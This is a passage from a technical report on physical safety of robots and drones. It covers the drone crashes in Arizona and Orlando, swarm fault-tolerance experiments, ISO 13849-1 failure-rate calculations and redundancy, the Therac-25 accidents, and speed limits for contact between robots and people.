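Neither account mentions a failed part or a software error before the impacts. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of the agency's records, lists the first case as a factual report and gives no probable cause. On these facts, much of the blame belongs to Amazon's scanning procedure. The company scanned for obstacles only in the morning and around midday, so a crane could stand on the route for hours before the next scan. The drones also failed to avoid a large crane in daylight with 10 miles of visibility, which suggests a performance insufficiency in their obstacle detection. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quoted by FLYING, argued that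 two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. This inference is reasonable because both flights relied on the same morning scan.

Wrong settings caused drones to collide at a show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024. The operator, Sky Elements, had set out 500 drones, each weighing about a kilogram, beside Lake Eola. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) reports investigators' conclusion that the show's centre was about 5 metres from the intended place in the software, so the system assigned drones to incorrect paths. Several drones crossed paths during take-off and collided. The show's heading was also wrong by about 7 degrees, which moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. One drone hit a seven-year-old boy and seriously injured him.

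A geofence, a software rule that keeps drones inside a set area, was supposed to protect the audience. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the heading error put the fence too close to the audience as well. The pilot's laptop also had a 5-metre buffer for the fence, although the company had recently reduced its standard to 1 metre. Because the flight paths and the fence had moved together, comparing them could not have revealed the error. Even a correctly placed fence may not stop a drone that has lost control after a collision.

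The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to check critical settings. The accident was therefore mainly a failure of procedure, and the physical damage came after the first mistakes. Better software might have helped by comparing the planned launch grid with the positions the drones reported from the ground, or by detecting that only 498 of the 500 drones had received an adjustment to the show's centre.

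A collision can also cause this kind of error. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an impact that shifts a robot's camera mount, making an obstacle appear farther from the planned path than it is. In this example, the planner chooses a route with too little clearance, and the obstacle leaves the camera's view as the robot turns. A collision monitor that uses the same estimate of the obstacle's position may also accept the route.

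If a bump turns a robot's camera by only 2 degrees, an object 3 metres away appears about 10 centimetres to one side of its true position. A proximity sensor on a separate mount could catch the error if it covers the right area and the robot still has room to stop. A robot should therefore check its cameras against a known landmark after even a minor bump, before it returns to full speed.

### Stopped and partly working machines

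On 12 June 2021, an employee at a Silgan Dispensing plant in Grandview, Missouri, was working on an automated guided vehicle, a driverless truck that moves goods around a site. RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview*, which copies an OSHA injury record, says that the vehicle had stalled. A second vehicle then struck the employee's leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. The employee went to hospital with a fractured right tibia.

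The stall was a failure of some kind, but neither source gives its cause or mentions a fault in the second vehicle. If the second vehicle was working normally, the main failure was in procedure, because nobody had kept traffic away from the repair. The second vehicle's sensors may also have been unable to detect a person in that position. The stall brought a person into a space that the site normally left to vehicles. A risk assessment that treats a stopped vehicle as safe because it no longer moves would omit the risk to the person repairing it.

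Researchers have measured how a failed robot affects the rest of a swarm, a group of simple robots that coordinate through local sensing and communication. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined how faults in individual robots would affect a swarm that stayed together by radio. They rated motor failure as potentially serious, because the immobile robot keeps transmitting and can hold the others back like an anchor. They considered a broken radio less serious, because the robot wanders off, and rated broken avoidance sensors similarly, because the other robots would avoid the faulty one.

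Their ratings concern the swarm's task, and a list based on danger to people could be very different. For example, a robot that cannot detect obstacles may run into a bystander, which is unlikely if the robot cannot move.

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested the anchoring effect with ten small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The robots moved as a flock towards an infrared beacon. Each one steered away from close neighbours, and after 2.5 seconds without having to, it turned towards the others' flashing infrared lights. The researchers made robots fail and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind, running each condition ten times.

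| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (baseline for comparison) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s, in the six runs that succeeded |

A completely dead robot was only an obstacle and added about a minute to the baseline. A robot with dead motors added about nine minutes, because it still flashed its light and its neighbours kept turning back towards it. With two such robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. The times varied a lot between runs, but the gap between 387 and 879 seconds is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment shows that a partial failure can be more disruptive than a complete one, but not that it does more physical harm, because the robots lost time and injured no one.

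Bjerknes and Winfield then calculated whether a larger swarm would be more reliable. In their model, the time needed to escape a failed robot is 87.9 seconds multiplied by the number of robots in the swarm. They assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing and that the swarm can tolerate failures in 10% of its members.

With 40 robots, an escape takes 3,516 seconds, almost an hour. During that time, 4.6 robots fail on average, but the swarm can tolerate only four, or 10%. Its reliability is therefore about 50%, compared with roughly 97% for ten robots. The researchers extrapolated the 10% limit from trials with ten robots, so these reliability figures are rough. Swarms whose members do not attract each other may behave differently.

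Whether a stopped robot is harmful also depends on its location. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) studied robots collecting resources in open and constrained spaces. Robots stuck in corridors blocked the others, but failures outside the corridors could reduce traffic and let the remaining robots work faster.

*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) measures whether failed robots help a swarm by comparing a swarm that contains them with a smaller one made up of only working robots. If the swarm with failed robots performs better, they are still useful, perhaps because they continue to share sensor readings. The e-pucks would probably do badly on this measure after a motor failure, since a smaller swarm of them moves faster and has no immobile robots holding it back.

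### Central traffic control

A central controller can give each robot its own route, decide which goes first at a crossing and close the area around a stalled vehicle. It can also keep other machines away after one has an accident. In Tolleson, the first drone's flight data stopped at 9:49:03, and the second drone left the delivery centre at 9:56:25. A system that suspended flights along a route whenever a drone disappeared would have had more than seven minutes to keep the second one on the ground.

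But central control can also spread a mistake. At Orlando, the operators planned all the flight paths together, so one misplaced centre affected the whole show. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes central monitoring as highly effective at detecting and correcting faults that come and go, but says it can be inflexible, hard to scale and a single point of failure. Fully self-organised swarms avoid these problems but may detect faults less accurately and react slowly. The paper proposes that robots form temporary central structures within an otherwise self-organised swarm.

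The controller also needs a better response to a problem than stopping every machine. Suppose two robots travel in line at 2 m/s, 0.3 metres apart, and start braking at the same instant. The leader, on a dry floor, slows at 4 m/s², but the follower, on a wet patch, slows at only 2 m/s². The leader stops after 0.5 metres, and the follower hits it at about 0.9 m/s. After the collisions at Orlando, the pilot judged it safer to continue the show than to pause it, because of the steps a pause involved, the drones' flight paths and the need to recover the drones in the air. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further incident.

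*No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) proposes using local "dead zones" to isolate a problem in a fleet of automated guided vehicles. Such a zone could have kept the second vehicle away from the employee in Missouri, if that vehicle was able to follow instructions. The zone would have to cover the repairer as well as the stalled machine, and stay closed until the repairer had left.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that during a run with 96 robots, one robot lost the link to the motion sensor in its base at 11:24. The system restarted the robot in place, and it returned to collecting training data at 11:37, while the other robots continued. The software is also designed to discard any command left over from before a restart, since an old command could make a robot respond to a situation that no longer exists. This is encouraging evidence that a lost sensor link can affect only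 one robot, but it does not test what happens when a failed robot rolls into its neighbours.

Traffic control can do little for the person behind the parked robot. If the runaway robot's brakes fail 3 metres away, it arrives 1.5 seconds later. Suppose the controller detects the failure after half a second. It cannot brake the runaway robot, and moving the parked one would expose the person to a faster impact. It can sound an alarm, but the person then has one second to hear it, understand it and step away.

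## Failure rates, redundancy and shared causes

The person behind the parked robot was in danger because another robot's brakes had failed. Brakes seldom fail, but a manufacturer deciding whether to fit a second brake needs to know their failure rate and whether a single event could disable both brakes.

### Dangerous failures per hour

A safety function is something a machine's controls do to protect people, such as stopping an arm when somebody opens the gate to its cell. BSI (2023) defines a dangerous failure as one that prevents a safety function from operating when required, or makes it less likely to operate. For example, a scanner that no longer detects people has failed dangerously. If it instead reports people in an empty room, the machine stops unnecessarily, which is not a dangerous failure unless stopping causes harm.

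The main standard for these controls is ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 1* (fourth edition, 2023). It assigns each safety function one of five performance levels according to its rate of dangerous failures, or PFH. Earlier editions called PFH the "probability of dangerous failure per hour", and the current one calls it the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour". The change is not technical, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

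The table uses the bands in DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide to the previous edition. DGUV's summary of the main changes in 2023 lists no change to the bands. The last column converts each band into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
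| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Designers choose the level a function needs by considering how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. Under the 2023 edition, designers normally assume that the hazardous event will happen. If they think it unlikely, they may lower the required level by one step, but must justify this in writing.

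### From parts to a performance level

Suppose the wheeled robot's protective stop needs a scanner to detect people, a controller to process the signal and a relay to cut the motor's power. On average, the scanner takes 50 years to fail dangerously, the controller 100 and the relay 60. If any one of them fails, the stop fails, so their rates add up:

1/50 + 1/100 + 1/60 ≈ 0.047 failures per year

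This is one failure in about 21 years, or 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which falls in level b. For most designs, better parts could raise this only to level c, because the standard caps the average time to failure of a single chain of parts at 100 years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. To reach level d, the designer has to add self-tests, a second chain or both.

The calculation treats each part as equally likely to fail in its first week and its tenth year. DGUV acknowledges that this assumption does not hold for parts that wear heavily, such as brakes. The standard therefore sets a deadline for the owner to replace a wearing part, and the calculated failure rate no longer applies if the owner misses it.

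The result is also less exact than it looks. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 3* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFH, notes that different methods can give different values for the same design. The input data can also be poor. IEEE's presentation *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you* (2023) lists as a technical flaw that the new edition lets designers determine a performance level without failure data. The criticism is fair, but DGUV explains that the edition allows this only when designers have no reliability data and cannot use the standard's typical values. For control logic, they can then assume an average of ten years to a dangerous failure in most designs, and can claim level c at best.

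### The levels that ISO 10218 sets for robots

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required level d for every safety function of an industrial robot, with a structure that keeps working after any single fault. The 2025 edition sets a default for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level d for the protective stop and for the 250 millimetres per second speed limit, but only level c for the emergency stop button. The button's level may be lower because people use it as a backup when other protections have not worked. Designers can depart from a default if they do a more extensive risk assessment.

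The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I robots are too weak to pose a significant hazard, and their safety functions usually need only level b. All other industrial robots are in Class II. A robot's class depends on what its arm can physically do, ignoring any limits its safety functions impose (Freda and Pera, 2025). A manufacturer therefore can't put a powerful arm in Class I by limiting its force in software.

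Another change gives designers more freedom over structure. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by the robot-control maker KEBA, lists an option that sets a maximum PFH of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ and, unlike the alternatives, does not mention tolerance of a single fault. Designers who choose it apparently don't need a second chain, but they must achieve a lower failure rate than the upper limit of level d. In the European Union, both parts of the 2025 edition have been harmonised standards since 7 September 2026, so regulators presume that a robot built to them meets the legal requirements they cover.

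### Fifty failures a year

A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour sounds negligible for one robot. If the robot runs for 5,000 hours a year, its owner would wait an average of 2,000 years for a dangerous failure of that safety function. But a manufacturer with 100,000 such robots should expect

10⁻⁷ × 100,000 × 5,000 = 50

dangerous failures of that function every year. At 10⁻⁶, the upper end of level d, it should expect 500.

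Few of these failures are likely to injure anyone, because a broken stop function does no harm until someone needs it. Suppose a person steps into each robot's path once every 800 working hours, and each robot tests its stop function at the start of every 8-hour shift. If the test finds every failure, a broken stop function goes unnoticed for 4 hours on average. The chance that someone needs it in that time is 4/800, or 0.5%. Across the fleet, someone would then step in front of a robot with a broken stop function about once every four years, and even then the person might step aside.

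Without the tests, almost all of the 50 failures would remain hidden until somebody stepped in front of the robot. The PFH would be the same, but about 200 times as many people would step in front of a robot that did not stop. The example uses the test frequency that ISO 13849-1 requires of single-chain designs that rely on testing, which is at least 100 tests for each time someone needs the function. DGUV calculates that reducing this to 25 tests would raise the probability of failure by only about 10%.

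The figure of 50 is an average. If the robots fail independently, most years will have between 36 and 64 failures. A bad batch of relays or a faulty update could instead cause thousands of failures in one week after years with hardly any.

### Two votes out of three

Engineers often protect against a failed part by installing more than one. Suppose three sensors each report whether a drone has landed, and the software accepts the answer that at least two of them give. If each sensor is wrong with probability p, and the sensors err independently, exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. The vote is therefore wrong with probability

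3p² − 2p³

If each sensor errs once in every 1,000 times the software needs an answer, the vote errs about 3 times in a million. A single sensor therefore errs more than 300 times as often as the vote.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a voltage surge in a shared power supply. These shared errors occur 50 times in a million demands, and voting can't remove any of them. The other errors add about 2.7, so the vote is wrong about 53 times in a million. Adding two more identical sensors and taking the majority of all five would only reduce this to 50.

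Sensors can also fail together even when no single event breaks them all. Suppose it is raining on 1% of demands, and each lidar is wrong 10% of the time in rain and never in dry weather. Each lidar still errs once in 1,000 demands overall. Even if the lidars' errors in rain are independent of each other, the vote is wrong on 2.8% of demands in the rain, or 280 in a million demands overall.

| Arrangement | Wrong answers per million demands |
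|---|---|
| One sensor | 1,000 |
| Two of three, independent errors | 3 |
| Two of three, 5% of errors shared | 53 |
| Three of five, 5% of errors shared | 50 |
| Two of three, errors only in rain | 280 |

An engineer who tested three lidars separately and multiplied their error rates would therefore underestimate the vote's failure rate by a factor of nearly 100. In rain heavy enough to make every lidar give a false reading every time, the vote would be no better than a single lidar. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as the contact switches that Amazon left off its MK30 drone, gives much better protection, but two lidars could still outvote one switch in the rain.

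Voting among three chains is common in aircraft, but according to DGUV, machines with more than two chains are extremely rare. A factory robot can usually stop safely, so its designers can fit two chains and let either one stop it. If each chain misses a person once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both miss once in a million. But a false alarm in either chain also stops the robot, which is less of a problem in a factory than for a drone in flight.

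### Shared causes in the standard

Engineers call the fraction of dangerous failures that affect both chains the beta factor, β. Suppose the wheeled robot gets a second chain identical to the first, and a daily test finds every failure. The stop then fails if one chain breaks and the other breaks before the next test, at a rate of about

λ²T = (5.3 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24 ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

where λ is the failure rate of one chain and T is the time between tests in hours. This would be far better than level e requires. But with β at 2%, shared failures add 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 100 times as much, and the robot only reaches level d. With β at 10%, the rate is 5.3 × 10⁻⁷.

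However reliable the parts are, a second chain can reduce the failure rate by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 50 when β is 2% and 10 when it is 10%. DGUV says that a β of 10% or higher removes almost all the benefit of redundancy. This slightly overstates the loss, since a tenfold reduction is still worth having, but independent chains in this example would have reduced the failure rate several thousandfold.

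Designers can rarely measure β, so ISO 13849-1 gives them a checklist worth 100 points, and a design with more than one chain needs at least 65. The method treats 65 points as equivalent to a β of 2%.

| Measure against shared failures | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination or electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
| Physical separation of the signal paths | 15 |
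| Protection against overloads | 15 |
| Protection against other environmental conditions | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible shared failures during development | 5 |
| Training for designers and maintenance staff | 5 |

A pair of identical sensors earns no points for using different technologies, but it can still score 70 and pass even if the designers also ignore environmental conditions. The pair could then count as having a β of 2% even if the same rain blinds both sensors. The 2023 edition helps prevent this by calling for a documented engineering assessment of typical shared causes, based on how people will use the machine.

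The calculation might omit a performance insufficiency, such as a lidar's trouble with rain. Engineers call a failure systematic if its cause lies in the design, manufacture, documentation or use of a product, and the standard requires precautions against such failures rather than assigning them a rate. DGUV warns that if designers neglect these precautions, for example by using a product in the wrong environment, even the best failure probabilities are of no benefit.

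### Thirty million hours without a failure

A manufacturer might try to avoid these assumptions by running its robots and counting the failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is no higher than 10⁻⁷, the manufacturer needs a test long enough that a robot with that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

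e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/λ ≈ 30 million hours

One robot running day and night would take about 3,400 years to complete the test. If one failure occurred during the test, the required operating time would rise to about 47 million hours.

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly measure the reliability of software in aircraft and other systems on which lives depend. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, they calculated that engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

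Fixing errors as testing finds them doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs. For one program to reach the target failure rate, its programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of these would have taken 340,000 years of testing.

Redundancy would let engineers test each version of a program to a modest level of reliability and multiply their failure rates, but only if the versions fail independently. No feasible test can show that they do. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who concluded from this that the versions were independent would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 300 times too low.

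The best-known experiment on this question found that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions written and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. If two versions failed independently at that rate, both would fail on about one input in two million. According to Butler and Finelli, the experiment produced far more joint failures than that. They still regard independence as a reasonable assumption for physical faults if the computers have separate housings and power supplies and enough shielding.

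Later work has mostly accepted that testing can demonstrate only limited reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

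Butler and Finelli's pessimism applies to failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which level e requires. Most safety functions of industrial robots need only level d, which requires a rate below 10⁻⁶. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 million hours, or one year of operation by 600 robots. The fleet of 100,000 robots would accumulate the 30 million hours needed to demonstrate 10⁻⁷ in about three weeks.

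These hours count as evidence only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A broken stop function looks normal until someone tests or needs it, so a million hours without an accident may include many hours with a broken stop. The robots also have to stay the same and work in representative conditions for the evidence to apply. If the manufacturer changes the software every month, evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one, and a dry summer gives little information about how lidars work in the rain. The evidence also arrives only after people have begun working beside the robots.

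### What breakdown and injury records show

Early field robots broke down far more often than any performance level would suggest. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, cite average times between failures of 6 to 20 hours for robots in urban search and rescue and military use. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined 10 studies of 15 robot models, including robots that searched the rubble of the World Trade Center.

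A failure every 20 hours is a rate of 0.05 per hour, half a million times higher than 10⁻⁷. The comparison is rough because these studies counted all kinds of failures, including many that would only have stopped the work, and because the robots are more than 20 years old and worked in very harsh places. Still, the figures show that a robot with a very reliable stop function can break down every day, and people then have to approach it to repair it.

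Injury records are much sparser. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in a national census of workplace deaths. In 32 of them, the robot struck or otherwise contacted the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the 41 deaths (59%) happened during maintenance. OSHA likewise says that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment.

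The number of deaths caused by failed hardware is unknown, because Layne has no category for them and the census descriptions are often short. The count of 24 maintenance deaths also doesn't show how many of the people killed had entered a robot's cell, since only 10 of the 41 descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain.

Maintenance and hardware failure can also both contribute to the same death. Of the 17 deaths for which the type of maintenance is known, 12 happened while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Something had probably already gone wrong with the machine, even if the robot moved exactly as programmed. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. The worker was within reach because of the debris, but cutting and locking off the power would have prevented the death.

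Two other sets of records cover injuries. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in reports of severe injuries to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and the main injuries were finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* found that 58% of claims involved contact with objects and equipment, and 21% involved overexertion and similar strains. These categories describe what happened to the worker but don't show whether a brake had failed or a sensor had failed to detect someone, and the study of severe injuries calls for more structured and detailed accounts.

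The records don't give a risk per robot either. Each period of five or six years had seven to nine deaths, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that each robot became less deadly, but the comparison is between American deaths and global installations. Layne also believes the search missed some cases, because it could find a death only if the description contained a word such as "robot" or "driverless".

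### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson has long argued that engineers confuse reliability with safety. A reliable part meets its specification, but an accident can happen even when every part does. Her systems approach, called STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts using it look for the causes of accidents in interactions among software, machines, operators and managers, as well as in broken components.

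Analysts using the STAMP-based method check each command for four kinds of danger. The controller may fail to give the command when people need it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or end it too early or too late. For a robot's stop command, PFH covers hardware failures that prevent the stop, but not a stop that works as designed and hurts somebody.

Several accidents support her view. Better relays would not have prevented the overrun at Warsaw, the crane strikes in Arizona or the collisions at the Orlando drone show. They also would not have helped in the simulations by Sun and colleagues, where a humanoid's emergency stops often failed although no part was broken.

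Reliability engineers can reply that their standards already accept much of this. DGUV says that safety-related controls reduce risk only if designers defined the safety function correctly from the outset. For each function, the 2023 edition requires designers to specify in writing what triggers it, how quickly it must respond and what happens if the power fails. They must then check this specification, test the finished function and have a plan for avoiding systematic failures. But designers can complete all these documents and still overlook a situation, such as the robot stopping while an arm is inside a cart. A method that starts from the interactions is more likely to find it.

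The engineers' stronger reply is that brakes and relays wear out, and STAMP does not calculate how often they fail. An analyst who identifies "the robot does not stop when commanded" as a danger still needs failure rates to decide whether one brake is enough and when to replace it.

Which method deserves more effort depends on the machine. If a humanoid makes an emergency stop once every 100 hours, and 1% of those stops injure someone even though every part works, it causes 10⁻⁴ injuries per hour. Improving the stop function from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would reduce the total injury rate by less than 1%, even if every such failure caused an injury. For a fixed arm that can stop in any position without hurting anyone, the same improvement could remove most of the remaining risk.

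## Protection that holds when the software is not obeyed

Even a very reliable stop function depends on a sensor, a controller and a relay, but some protections need none of these. For example, an arm that weighs 3 kilograms and has a weak motor can't hit anyone very hard, whatever commands its software sends. The table lists seven protections, starting with those that depend least on software.

| Protection | What it needs from software | Failures it survives | How it can fail |
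|---|---|---|---|
| Low mass and weak motors | nothing | wrong commands, false readings, a runaway motor | the robot holds something sharp, hot or heavy |
| Mechanical stops | nothing | wrong commands, false readings, a runaway motor | the stop breaks, or the person is within the arm's permitted range |
| Fences | nothing | a runaway arm, some flying debris | the person is inside, or an object flies over the top |
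| Spring-applied brakes | nothing, if a switch can cut their current | loss of power, a crashed computer | wear, oil or a broken coupling |
| Hard-wired interlocks | nothing | wrong commands, a crashed computer | the contacts weld together, or someone disables the switch |
| Safety-rated controllers | a small, well-tested program | any single fault in the controller | wrong settings, or one cause that disables both chains |
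| Ordinary code | everything | faults it can detect and still has the motors to correct | any false assumption about sensors, motors or surroundings |

The order doesn't rank the protections by overall value. A steel block stops an arm at the same angle whether or not anyone is nearby, but ordinary code may detect that a lamp's cord has caught on a pitcher.

### Blocks, fences, springs and wires

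A mechanical stop is a solid block that the arm hits at the end of its range. The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety*, a guide for campus laboratories, calls for stops that work at the robot's maximum speed and load. If an arm with an effective mass of 20 kilograms hits a stop at 2 m/s and comes to rest within 1 centimetre, the average force is 4,000 newtons. The arm decelerates at about 20 times the acceleration of gravity, so whatever is in the gripper may fly out.

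Software can limit a joint's angle too. Universal Robots, a maker of lightweight arms, offers "software-based axis limiting" certified to performance level d. Such a limit is far easier to adjust for each task than a steel block, but it works only if the robot can still stop.

Fences protect people outside them, but someone repairing the robot may be inside, where a barrier can add to the danger. OSHA describes a robot that completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. The employee might have been able to move away if there had been open space behind them.

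In a spring-applied brake, an electromagnet holds the brake open while current flows, and a spring closes it when the current stops, so a power failure applies the brake. DGUV warns that wear or oil can reduce the braking torque until a vertical axis sinks or falls. Suppose the shoulder that needs 24 newton-metres to hold a tray has a brake rated at 40 newton-metres. If oil reduces the braking torque to 25, the arm stays up and nobody notices the loss. If the torque drops to 20, the arm falls at about a sixth of its free-fall acceleration.

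The brake stays open until something cuts its current. If only the robot's main program can do that, the brake may stay open while the motor runs if that program crashes. A hard-wired interlock avoids this by routing the current through a switch. When someone opens the gate to the robot's cell, two contacts separate, the motors lose power and the brakes close. However, the switch detects only the gate opening, so it doesn't stop the robot if a person climbs the fence. The interlock may also depend on software. Leveson writes in *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

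Safety-rated controllers run software, but engineers design them to tolerate faults. ISHN's *ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012*, which summarises an earlier American robot standard, lists the main conditions. No single fault may disable the safety function, and the controller must detect a fault before anyone next needs the function. It must then keep the robot in a safe state until someone corrects the fault. A controller that meets all these conditions will still enforce the wrong distance if a technician enters one.

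Feng and colleagues recommend combining ordinary code that checks whether a planned action is physically safe with hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during the action. They would judge how controllable a robot is partly by how quickly its hardware interlocks respond.

### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

Software in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did much of the work that hardware had done in earlier models. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had helped build two predecessors, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, whose computers only made them more convenient to use. Their hardware could work without the computer and kept its standard interlocks. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on the computer to monitor the hardware and decided not to duplicate all the existing safety mechanisms.

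Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six known accidents exposed patients to massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Programming errors contributed to the accidents. Some took effect only if the operator acted within a very short interval. Thousands of hours of earlier use had not revealed them.

The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to the Therac-25 deaths in Tyler, Texas, but the error injured nobody on the Therac-20. Leveson and Turner report that hardware interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked, limited the consequences. This is unusually direct evidence for keeping interlocks, although the machines also differed in other ways.

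The Therac-25's sensors also failed to reveal the overdoses. The chambers that measured radiation saturated under such a concentrated beam and indicated a low dose. This was a performance insufficiency, and better code alone could not have recovered the true dose from those readings.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, but did not justify the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the supposed failure or find anything wrong with the switch. AECL changed the design and told users that the machine was safer, but more overdoses followed.

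AECL eventually added a circuit that detected unsafe radiation and shut off the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner call this an independent safety mechanism against both hardware failures and software errors. Even a robot with perfect software can benefit from a similar device, because a circuit that cuts power when an arm moves too fast works regardless of why the arm is moving.

Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They argue that hardware usually has fewer ways to fail than software, so its failures are easier to protect against. They also warn against blaming an accident on a single cause. Interlocks would not have corrected AECL's failure to investigate the first reports properly.

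### How fast a robot may touch someone

A robot that works beside people can't have a fence around it, so engineers try to make contact harmless. In 2016 ISO published contact limits for industrial robots in ISO/TS 15066. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of ISO 10218, includes such limits in Annex M, which offers guidance rather than requirements. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO carried over the earlier limits unchanged.

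The method treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue, with stiffness k. When the robot hits, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the tissue has absorbed an energy of

½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Here v is the robot's speed before contact, m_R is its effective mass and m_H is the effective mass of the body part. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

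v = F/√(μk)

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a chest with an effective mass of 40 kilograms. Then μ is 8 kilograms. With a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a limit of 280 newtons, the robot may move at

v = 280/√(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

These constants give 0.80 m/s for an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms. The review's results imply about 0.88 m/s for the same arm and body part, so the example is slightly conservative.

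The speed limit for contact with the chest falls as a robot gets heavier, but it levels off near 0.28 m/s because the chest can recoil. For a 50-kilogram robot, the limit is 0.38 m/s. The 50-kilogram wheeled robot that slid on the wet floor reached the person at about 1.4 m/s, nearly four times that limit.

A person already against a wall cannot recoil, so μ rises to the robot's full 10 kilograms. The force limit also falls to 140 newtons, because people tolerate a sustained squeeze less well than a brief blow. The permitted speed is then 0.28 m/s. ISO's method uses the lower force limit but still assumes recoil, which gives 0.31 m/s. According to the review, this method can underestimate the risk to someone who cannot recoil. Neither calculation includes the force of a motor that keeps pushing after contact.

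The force limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the adults began to feel pain. ISO doubles the values for brief contact, except on the skull, forehead and face. A child or a frail person may tolerate less, and industrial standards were not written for them. ISO stated that ISO/TS 15066 did not apply to non-industrial robots, though its principles could be useful elsewhere. ISO also expected the limits to change in later editions. The first part of the current standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household products.

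### Unable to go faster, or told not to

Suppose two robot arms each have an effective mass of 10 kilograms and a speed limit of 0.63 m/s. One has a powerful motor and relies on software to enforce the limit. The other has a small motor and gears that can't drive it faster than 0.5 m/s. An electric motor on a fixed supply voltage has a top speed because it generates an opposing voltage as it turns, and the gears reduce that speed.

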